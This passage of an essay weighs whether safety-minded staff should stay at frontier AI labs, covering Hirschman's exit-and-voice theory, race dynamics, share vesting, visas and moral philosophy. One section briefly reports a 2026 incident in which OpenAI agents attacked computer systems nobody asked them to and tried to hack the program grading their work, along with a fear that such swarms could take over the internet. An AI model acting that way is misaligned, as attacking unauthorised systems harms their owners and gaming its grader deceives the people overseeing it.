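Influence from inside can fade for the same reason, since managers have less cause to listen to people whose work they can do without. It will probably last longer for someone whose agreement the lab requires before it trains or releases a model. But the lab wrote that requirement, so a researcher who stays because of it needs to know who could remove it.

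## The case for staying, and the replies to it

A lab worker's objections carry more weight if her managers think she might leave. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and people who defend staying at a frontier lab often rely on half of his argument.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman concluded that competition from trucks had made freight service on Nigeria's railways worse, although economists would have expected it to force the railways to improve. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks instead of complaining, and the managers hardly felt their departure because the government covered the railways' losses. A lab with plenty of money and applicants is in a similar position, since each resignation does it little harm and removes someone who would have objected.

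But managers can ignore people who stay and object. Hirschman thought this was less likely if the person could credibly threaten to leave. Suppose a researcher asks for a two-week delay that would cost her lab $5 million, and losing her would cost it $20 million. On money alone, the lab should agree only if it thinks the chance that she will resign over a refusal is above 25%. If her managers know she will never leave, refusing costs the lab nothing. If she has threatened to resign three times and stayed each time, they will probably put the chance well below 25%. But if ten equally valuable researchers threaten to resign together, the lab should agree if it thinks the chance that they will all go is above 2.5%.

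Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people try to repair an organisation before they give up on it. It keeps the most concerned people there long enough to be useful, and it can make their threats to leave more convincing, since managers know that a loyal employee does not want to go. But very loyal people may put off leaving for so long that nobody believes they will, and then they lose their influence. Employers therefore have a motive to encourage more loyalty than is good for their employees.

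Hirschman also saw that some organisations are hard to leave fully. A researcher who quits a lab, for example, still has to live in the world that its models affect. People in this position may feel that they have to stay to prevent the worst, and the feeling gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman was thinking partly of officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War but hardly ever resigned in protest. Some became recognised in-house dissenters, whose colleagues could listen politely, predict what they would say and discount it. Coxon's description of Anthropic, where staff debated the risks at length and carried on building, sounds much like this.

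But Hirschman also thought that if a powerful state was on a dangerous course, it might be good that some of its more enlightened officials were too spineless to resign, because they would still be in office when the crisis came. Many safety researchers make a similar argument for staying at their labs, though they describe their own motives more favorably.

### Safety research needs the labs' models

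The simplest reason to stay is that someone has to make the models safe. 80,000 Hours points out that safety researchers inside a lab have stronger models, more computing power and more information than they would elsewhere, and that labs find these jobs hard to fill. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) adds that slowing AI down helps mainly by giving safety research more time, so someone has to be doing the research. He also supports slowing down, but does not think outsiders are always better placed to bring it about. For instance, a lab can publish evidence that its own models are dangerous or support a law that restrains it.

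Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so looking for such faults would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do have these faults, and he believes that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

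One reply is that advancing capabilities leaves less time for the alignment research that must be done before very advanced systems exist. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received. One of the experts accepted that some alignment research gets easier with a very advanced system to study. But suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without such a system and 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years between the first such system and a disaster. Researchers can solve half of the problem in those 5 years, so they need 10 years beforehand to solve the other half. If they would have had exactly 10, capabilities work that brings the system forward by a year leaves them with only 9.

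The figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning is good, and it counts against capabilities work but not against most safety jobs. Amodei's point does not give a pretraining researcher a reason to stay either. If researchers have not yet had time to learn all they can from current models, safety research does not need bigger ones yet.

A safety researcher could also do her work elsewhere, and this became easier in 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and he reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that some had begun work by November. These evaluators may see much of what staff see without depending on the company for their careers. However, there will be few such posts, and evaluators can criticise how a lab trains its models but can't change it. The argument for staying is therefore strongest for people whose research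 alters the training itself.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. If most people who worry about AI work for one company, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it, and a mistake there would affect nearly all of them. He joined anyway because he thought the work he wanted to do, on the character of the company's model, would achieve more there than anywhere else. That reason doesn't apply to a researcher whose work would be about as useful at a university or a government institute.

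### What insiders know, and how it changes them

Employees also see things that outsiders don't. They may learn what a model did in testing weeks before the company publishes a report, or learn about an incident that the company never reports. Carlsmith's list of useful things an AI company can do includes telling the public and officials about the technical situation, and "freaking out at the right time". Someone has to be inside the company to know when that time has come. One of 80,000 Hours' experts thought that safety researchers do more good by influencing colleagues than through their papers.

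But the job also affects how people interpret what they see. Another of the experts, who was fairly favourable to lab jobs, had noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. This expert suspected motivated reasoning and social pressure. A third described how this could happen. Someone might join OpenAI or DeepMind to learn skills, make friends among the researchers and come to admire the systems. They could end up thinking the danger is overblown without ever having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

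The expert who had noticed this pattern was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend part of their careers inside labs and part outside. That seems a better use of inside knowledge than staying indefinitely. A researcher who spends two years at a lab and then two at an independent evaluator takes her understanding of the technology with her, and has to defend her views to people who don't own shares in the company. But she gives up access she may not get back.

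An employee's inside knowledge is also of little use to the public if she keeps it to herself. Her presence may mislead people into assuming that the company isn't reckless, since someone so worried works there. Few employees publish anything as explicit as Carlsmith's essay, which he wrote partly to prevent this. In it he says that neither Anthropic nor any other company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that his joining should not suggest otherwise.

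### A careful lab and a careless one

Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence is the "race to the top", in which a careful company's practices spread to its rivals. In his November essay he gives the example of recruitment. Many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turn down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

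His testimony is obviously biased, but one of his critics supports it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. CA23 also thinks Anthropic's models are clearly less prone to everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's.

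Carlsmith compares the actual world with one without Anthropic, and feels worse about the second. He also notes that the comparison requires imagining what all of the company's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be doing excellent safety research elsewhere.

A lab can be more careful than its rival and still do no good. In an example with invented numbers, a careless lab that reaches very powerful AI first causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, and a careful lab 5% of the time. If the careful lab joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 7.5%. But if the competition makes both labs hurry, and this raises each one's risk by a third, the overall risk returns to 10%, the same as if the careful lab had stayed out. If the careful lab's example also lowers the careless lab's risk from 10% to 8%, the competition would have to raise both labs' risks by more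 than half before the careful lab did net harm. Amodei thinks the influence on rivals is strong, while Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's effect on the race is worse. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up.

Nate Soares, a longstanding critic of the race to build superintelligence, is less interested in that balance. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a November post under the name So8res (2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life if one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He thinks Anthropic's leaders are failing at this. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper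 asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been talking about Anthropic, which Coxon almost immediately denied.

In Amodei's favour, his essays propose laws to limit the speed of AI development, and a company that only wanted to win would have little reason to ask for them. But Soares's standard is that leaders do everything in their power, which easily includes giving a plain answer on television. By the same standard, an employee who says she works at a lab only because nobody can stop the race should be able to say what she has done to help stop it.

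CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company has a different strategy, which is to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Amodei explicitly denies that his race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

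Whatever Anthropic intends, its usable lead will probably be less than a month, according to CA23. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which he thinks would make a real difference. If both are right, the lead would supply less than a twelfth of that time, and the rest would have to come from agreements with other labs and governments. Those agreements are the second and third steps of his plan, and Anthropic can't take either step alone. The case for working at a careful lab therefore depends heavily on whether the lab is helping to bring such agreements about.

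Some critics don't think a leading company should set the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when he proposed his plan. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the company's belief in its own safety gives it licence to favour its business, which is close to Zarkesh's complaint that an altruistic reason to stay ahead makes compromises easier to justify. Neither criticism shows that a less careful leader would be better, but both show why the company's opinion of itself is poor evidence.

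A lab can be the best available and still be "insufficient to meet the moment", as Mowshowitz (2026) puts it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But even a firm verdict on the company does not settle whether an individual should work there. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he would not rule out working there if it didn't. He thinks someone who joins an organisation should expect by default to strengthen whatever it is already doing, and if that is harmful, their work probably will be too. But a particular job can be an exception. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and believes they are right to be there.

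By that reasoning, a safety researcher at a reckless lab may have a better case for staying than an equally able one at a careful lab, because her colleagues are less likely to do the work without her. A pretraining researcher can't use the exception, since the organisation is already working to make models more powerful, and to justify staying she has to defend the company as a whole.

### The benefits, and doubts about the danger

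Some employees stay because they think the work will do enormous good. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Anyone who shares his hopes has to consider the people who will die of diseases that AI could cure if the labs delay.

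About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so reducing its probability by 0.375 percentage points would save 30 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, delay saves more lives than it loses if each year of it reduces the risk by more than about 0.4 points, even if future generations count for nothing. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% will easily believe that a year of careful work could do that, but it would be impossible if the total risk were only 0.1%.

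So the disagreement about benefits is mostly a disagreement about danger. Carlsmith, who thinks there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, does not believe that the medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone building superintelligence. He suspects that even a completely selfish person would do better to wait a few years until it was safer. The only justification he sees left is that someone else will build it anyway. Amodei still thinks a full stop would be infeasible and undesirable, but he too now wants the labs to slow down, so an Anthropic employee who cites the cures as a reason to keep up the present pace is going further than he does.

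Other employees think the danger is overstated, and they have a reasonable case. Nobody has yet seen an AI system that could escape all human control, so estimates of the risk depend on guesses about future systems. Companies also gain from making their products sound powerful. Stratechery sympathizes with cynics who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, noting that the company described one model as too dangerous for the public and released a version with guardrails two months later. CA23 concedes that if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, Anthropic's strategy might be the best one. Employees who have studied the evidence and reached this view don't need the other arguments for staying.

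Sceptics do have to explain why so many people with access to unreleased models are more worried than they are. Labs attract people who already believe AI will be immensely powerful, which partly explains the difference. But it does not account for what happened in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast may be wrong, but sceptics need a reason to expect that such behaviour will stop before the agents get much more capable.

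### What staff have changed from inside

Employees often say they can do more from inside, and there is now some evidence to test this against. The largest joint effort is the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its own site later listed 1,171. The signatories asked only for a way to slow AI down later, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

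OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed the letter. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped to establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate, meaning that people who held this view would know that others held it too. A researcher at OpenAI who wants to slow down may keep quiet if she thinks nobody at Anthropic agrees, but she can see from the list of names that many do.

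In September, several employees of Anthropic went further. When Coxon resigned and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and that it was unclear whether it would find one in time. His colleague Samuel Marks also publicly confirmed the danger. Hubinger had directly answered the question that, by Soares's account, Amodei avoided on television. He might not have done so if Coxon had not resigned, and his reply made it harder for the company to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee.

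Statements like these inform the public. Their effect on what a lab does is harder to establish, since a decision that follows a protest may have had other causes.

The clearest case of staff forcing a decision is uncomfortable for people worried about safety, because the staff defeated a board whose purpose was to restrain the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. The threat worked for the reasons Hirschman gives, since it was credible and nearly unanimous, and ignoring it would have done the company great harm.

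Google's staff won a different kind of victory in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. According to press reports at the time, an executive told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is good evidence that the protest mattered. Google also made the pledge against AI weapons that it dropped in 2025, less than seven years later.

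The evidence from 2026 is weaker. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI-industry political group that some researchers had openly criticised. She describes this as part of the researchers' growing influence, but quotes nobody who says they caused the cancellation. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that employees' concerns prompted "meaningful clarifications and commitments" from OpenAI about its political activities. But it does not specify those clarifications or commitments, and the page encourages lab staff to use their influence.

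OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill to require independent audits. Both moves were part of the shift that employees claim some credit for and the company attributes to its technology. Curi's sources add that executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. All of these explanations could be partly true. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source regretted the researchers' influence and so had no obvious motive to flatter them. A White House official, however, described the company as an incredible partner.

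There is little evidence beyond the order of events that employees influenced Amodei's September essay. He took its title from their letter, linked to the letter, and published the essay within a week of Coxon's resignation. But he attributes his change of mind to the speed at which AI was improving itself and to the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Staff may have influenced him in private, but nothing in the essay shows that Anthropic would have kept outside evaluators out if its employees had said nothing.

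Nearly all of these decisions concerned donations, laws, contracts or the choice of a chief executive. There is far less evidence that staff pressure has led a lab to train a model more slowly or not at all. Anthropic did delay a training run in 2026, but said it did so to improve security. Employees who stay to influence the speed of development therefore hope to do something their colleagues have not yet clearly done. They may have a better chance now. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation, or their best researchers will leave.

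### When staying is defensible

A worker who thinks the danger is serious first needs a role in which she can affect it. Some roles let her do that without persuading anyone. A security engineer, for example, reduces the risk by preventing the theft of a model, and 80,000 Hours guesses that such work is beneficial however responsible the company is. For a worker who relies on persuasion, rank matters a great deal. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours favoured taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. The organisation says that a wish to influence a company's culture should not be a big reason to join.

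Another expert, who thought people worried too much about speeding up capabilities, advised employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing their job well and the rest acting as part of the company's conscience, since managers listen to good performers. This is sensible advice for a safety researcher, but a pretraining researcher who follows it spends 95% of her time on the work that worries her, and whatever she achieves in the other 5% has to outweigh the harm that work does.

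She can get some idea of whether it does by naming a decision that went differently in the past year because of her. A delayed release would count, as would a test the lab added at her insistence or a published result it had wanted to keep private. An invitation to a meeting would not count, since the White House invited its dissenters too. An ordinary researcher's chance of swaying a major decision could be above or below the break-even point, so she should trust this record more than her hopes. A new arrival has no record yet and could give herself a year to build one.

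She also needs to be free to speak. An agreement like the one Carlsmith reached with Anthropic is a good start, but it can mean little if people who speak out suffer for it. One reader of the 80,000 Hours guide had represented about a hundred colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company. Afterwards the reader faced intimidating meetings over trivial comments, could not prove that this was retaliation, and became more reluctant to speak up. She can look at what happened to the last few people who publicly contradicted her lab's leaders. If they still have their jobs and responsibilities, she can probably speak too. At OpenAI, she would have to consider the three employees fired in October, whatever the true reason was.

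Third, she needs a point at which she would leave. Amodei says that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what would change the company's mind. An employee who relies on that sentence has no red line of her own and has left the decision to people with far more money at stake. Carlsmith can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

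A worker's decision about what would make her quit can add to her influence only if her managers know she has made it. Telling them exactly what would make her quit is riskier, because they might keep her from seeing the information that would show it had happened. She could tell them that she has written conditions for staying, and give the full list only to a friend outside the company.

These conditions support one another. A senior researcher who can speak freely but would never resign is in the position of Johnson's dissenters, and her colleagues will learn to discount her. A junior researcher who has firm red lines but no influence might as well leave now if she can do useful work elsewhere. A worker who lacks only the freedom to speak can ask for it before she considers resigning. If the lab refuses, she will have learned something about how it treats bad news.

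## Money, family, visas and other limits on leaving

A researcher who concludes she ought to leave a lab may stay for years because of what she would lose by leaving. For many employees, the main loss would be money they have not yet received. Others could lose the right to live in the country, or have relatives who depend on their pay. "I can't afford to leave" may therefore be a serious reason for one employee and a weak one for a colleague.

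### How shares tie people to a lab

Frontier labs pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest in instalments. Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $2 million in shares, vesting equally over 16 quarters. She receives shares worth $125,000 for each quarter she stays. If the share price then rises fivefold, leaving a quarter earlier means giving up $625,000, even though her job is the same.

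Suppose the share price reaches that level by the end of her first year. She owns shares worth $2.5 million and would forfeit another $7.5 million by resigning. The rise makes leaving far more expensive, but she is now rich enough to leave in comfort, which is easy to forget when she focuses on the $7.5 million.

A model that can do much of the lab's research unaided would frighten her, but it would probably also lead investors to value the company more highly. She would then have more reason to leave but also more money to gain by staying.

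With no further grants, she could leave after four years without forfeiting anything. But companies commonly add new ones. If the lab gives her another $1 million over 16 quarters at the end of each year, four of these top-ups will be vesting when the first grant ends. Together they bring her $250,000 a quarter even if the price never rises, so she would forfeit unvested grants whenever she left.

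The sums at Anthropic are larger than in this example. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages nearly $44 million each, though early employees hold far more than recent ones. *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (International Business Times, 2026) puts at least 400 of them above $100 million, while *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate of 600.

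Most of this wealth is still on paper. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately, but much of the rest is under a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four further releases between 15 December and 2 February, with more after the company publishes its annual results.

People easily confuse a lock-up with vesting. An employee who resigns loses her unvested shares, but she normally keeps the vested ones and can sell them when the lock-up ends. MarketWatch reports that former employees were among the holders who could sell on Anthropic's first day of trading. A researcher who says she is staying only until the lock-up ends can therefore usually leave earlier without losing her vested shares.

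Stock options are a partial exception. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron. Many companies give people who leave only about three months to use their options. Someone who uses them may owe tax on the gain before she can sell shares to pay it. That can be a good reason to get advice and move a resignation date by a few months.

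Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) reports that about 600 OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that Anthropic's sale in early 2026 was open to current and former employees with at least a year's service. Rules like these give recent hires who have doubts another reason to stay until they qualify.

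Waiting to sell shares is also a bet on their price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after about eight months to start a company, with roughly $700,000 in equity that he could not yet sell. According to 量子位's *OpenAI前员工刚跑路就喊话* (2026), he urged his former colleagues to sell when the company let them rather than hold out for a stock market listing, because he thought the labs' valuations were more likely to halve than to double.

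An employee's objections can also threaten her colleagues' money. A safety researcher who asks colleagues with equity to delay a product is asking all of them to accept a loss. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) suggests that this kind of financial threat helped decide the 2023 revolt in which OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return. Their equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company kept growing like an ordinary startup. They may also have liked Altman or distrusted the board, and outsiders can't separate these motives.

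### What Coxon and Kokotajlo put at risk

Jacob Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In the invented example, a researcher who resigned after four months would give up $250,000 in shares that would have vested two months later.

He did keep shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he gave up a large sum without facing poverty and still had a stake in one of Anthropic's rivals. That stake is very unlikely to have been his motive, since he warned that the whole industry, OpenAI included, might kill everyone.

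When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he risked losing equity that had already vested. OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox report quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The clause reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* covered any disparaging statement made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI’s reputation". Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to *openai exodus*, the equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million.

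Within days of the Vox report, OpenAI backed down. According to a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers, and to release former staff from it unless the clause bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

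Those terms let Kokotajlo keep the vested shares he had been ready to lose. But OpenAI still decided who could take part in its share sales, and vested shares are worth little to someone who can never sell them. CNBC reported the following month that the company would let current and former staff sell on equal terms. Confidentiality agreements remained in force. Platformer reported that in June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

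Kokotajlo could not have known that OpenAI would back down. His refusal and the publicity lowered the financial cost of leaving and speaking out for later employees. A calculation of how many hours one resignation delays a lab would not include that benefit.

### Visas, contracts and health insurance

A foreign researcher in the United States often works on an H-1B visa, which her employer sponsors. If she resigns, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. The deadline also applies to a husband and children who are there as her dependants. If she finds a new employer in time, she can start work as soon as it files its petition, and she does not have to enter the annual visa lottery again.

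Workers may also worry about permanent residence, especially those born in India, who may wait more than a decade for it. A worker generally keeps her place in the queue if the government approved the lab's petition for her at least 180 days ago, even if the lab withdraws the petition. However, her new employer usually has to repeat much of the paperwork.

For most visa holders, these rules affect the order of events more than the decision to leave. A researcher should find a new sponsor before resigning. But the rules do prevent her from taking some options that campaigners recommend, such as quitting immediately and living on savings while she protests, or doing independent research on a grant without an employer.

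Britain has a similar rule. When someone on a Skilled Worker visa leaves her job, the Home Office normally cuts her remaining permission to stay to 60 days. A researcher with a Global Talent visa has much more freedom, because no employer sponsors the visa.

Enforcement of non-compete terms, which forbid people to join a rival for some time after leaving, also depends on location. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them against employees. English courts do, if they go no further than reasonably needed to protect the employer's business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, with pay, and that six months was common among people working on its Gemini models.

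A former DeepMind researcher might lose touch with a fast-moving field during that year, which would harm her career. But universities and campaign groups are seldom competitors, so a non-compete is a poor reason to stay in work she thinks is wrong. A year's pay could also give her time to find something better. If DeepMind keeps her on the payroll during her notice period, however, she is still its employee and owes it loyalty, so she may have to postpone public criticism.

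The practical advice in *Do you work at an AI lab?* is only partly sound. The post says readers can quit at any time, whatever their contract says, and its template resignation letter is "effective immediately". That is roughly right in California. In Britain, an employee who left without notice would break her contract, and her employer could claim for its losses, though no court would order her back to work. The post also calls it questionable for a company to demand a signing bonus back from someone who leaves within a year. California has restricted such terms since January 2026 but still lets employers reclaim part of a signing bonus under certain conditions.

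In the United States, leaving a job can also mean losing health insurance. Federal law generally lets a former employee keep the company's plan for up to 18 months if she pays the full premium plus a 2% fee. The average family premium was about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF, so she would pay roughly $2,300 a month. Someone with millions in vested shares can easily afford that, but it may be very hard for a recruiter who joined last spring, has no vested shares and has a child with diabetes.

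### Whether other work is easy to find

*Do you work at an AI lab?* also says that anyone clever enough to work at a lab will easily find another job, perhaps for less pay, and that readers do not owe it to their families to stay. The author offers to help personally.

The claim about jobs is mostly true for experienced researchers and engineers. OpenAI's British company spent an average of about £2.3 million on each of its 110 staff in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). People like this could work in finance, medicine or ordinary software, and most could take a large pay cut and still earn more than nearly everyone they know.

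Someone who wants to keep working against the danger has fewer choices. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide. If a tenth of Anthropic's staff left to join them, the field would need nearly 50% more posts. Pay is also much lower. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000. That is a good income in Britain, but a researcher whose London mortgage was based on her lab salary might not be able to keep her home.

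More money for work outside the labs may soon be available. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014 and expects to grow. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, but some of their donations after that could fund jobs for colleagues who leave. Groups that depend on these donations would benefit if Anthropic's share price stayed high, so they might hesitate to criticize the company.

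A researcher who keeps $1.5 million of her vested shares after tax can live on $150,000 a year for ten years without a salary and do whatever outside work she thinks most useful, so her lack of a job offer is a weak reason for staying. A lab's policy officer or office manager may face less common difficulties and get far fewer offers, since other technology companies employ plenty of people with the same skills.

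The claim is far from true for the contractors who label data. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. They worked for an outsourcing firm, Sama, and held no OpenAI shares.

At $2 an hour, a full-time labeller earns about $1,040 a quarter. The researcher in the invented example forgoes 600 times as much by leaving one quarter early. But the researcher would still own $2.5 million, while a labeller who quit might be unable to pay rent. The amount someone gives up is therefore a bad measure of hardship. Better measures are what they would have left, who else would suffer and how soon they could find other work.

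The labeller also bears less responsibility. He contributes little, nobody consults him about what to build, and his labels may make the product safer. If his work is wrong at all, the need to feed his family easily justifies it. A pretraining researcher would need a far stronger reason than his, but usually has a weaker one.

### Reasons that justify staying, and reasons that excuse it

Philosophers distinguish a justification from an excuse. In J. L. Austin's 1956 account, someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but says she is not fully to blame. An employee has a justification for staying if leaving would be wrong, for instance because other people depend on her. She has only an excuse if she ought to leave but most people in her position would find it too hard.

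If her staying is justified, she has nothing to put right. If it is only excused, she is still doing something wrong, so she should look for a way to leave and, until she finds one, for a role in which she does less harm.

An engineer on an H-1B visa might have a daughter who is halfway through a treatment that doctors in their home country can't provide. If the engineer resigned without another sponsor, the family might have to leave the US within 60 days. Her duty to her daughter can justify staying at the lab, at least if her own work isn't directly causing something terrible. That justification lasts only while she has no alternative. It ends if a hospital software company offers to sponsor her at a salary that covers the treatment, even if she would lose $5 million in unvested shares.

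Many lab employees could meet their duties to their families without their lab jobs. A researcher who sends her parents $60,000 a year does owe them support, but if she has $2.5 million in vested shares, she can support them for decades after leaving. The post is too quick to dismiss what workers owe their families, but few families need a frontier lab salary.

#### How much a person must give up

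Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This very demanding standard would require them to give up luxuries, a prestigious career and most of a fortune whenever these matter less than the good that giving them up would do. Many philosophers think this leaves people too little room to live their own lives. Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that everyone may give their own interests extra weight, by some reasonable multiple, when comparing them with other people's.

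Scheffler did not put a number on the multiple, but suppose it is 100, so that a researcher may count her own losses 100 times as heavily as other people's. If resigning would be as bad for her as losing one year of healthy life, she may refuse unless it would save others more than 100 years of life. In the earlier invented example, one resignation saved nearly 17,000 lives on average, or about 680,000 years of life if each person had 40 years left. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, resigning would save 680 years, and she still ought to resign. Her own sacrifice would not be enough to justify staying, though she could justify it by showing that she does more good inside the lab or that the danger is tiny.

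Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that extra weight of this kind would permit too much. If a person may let someone die to avoid a large enough loss, the same extra weight would seem to let her kill someone to avoid it. Most people think doing harm needs a far better excuse than failing to prevent it. Under English law, a threat of death does not excuse murder, and the threat of losing a job does not count as duress for any crime.

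Lab employees are not murderers, and many of them contribute very little to any harm. Still, Kagan's point weakens a common defence, "I can't be morally required to give up so much." This is a good reply from a teacher urged to donate most of her salary. It is a weaker reply from a lab employee who believes her work endangers others, because she is being asked to stop endangering them, not to help them. The defence becomes stronger again if she resigns and someone insists that she must also spend the next ten years campaigning.

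#### Obligations taken on after the doubts began

Suppose a researcher began to have serious doubts in 2024, and in 2025 bought a house that she could afford only on a lab salary. She now says that the mortgage makes leaving impossible. The mortgage excuses her less than if she had bought the house before she had doubts, because she is partly responsible for her difficulty. Similarly, under English law, a man who voluntarily joins a violent gang generally can't plead duress if the gang later threatens him into committing a crime, because he should have foreseen the threat.

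A child born in 2025 had no part in his mother's choices, and he needs as much from her as a child born before her doubts began. He needs a safe home, food, schooling and her attention, but he has no claim to a particular house. So the obligations she took on after that point still count in full where other people really depend on her, but count for much less where they mainly protect a way of life.

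It is unreasonable to expect people to put off having children or buying a home because of every passing worry about their employer. The objection applies to someone who already had serious doubts when she signed the mortgage, and it is strongest if she half knew that the mortgage would keep her from leaving.

#### Giving the money away

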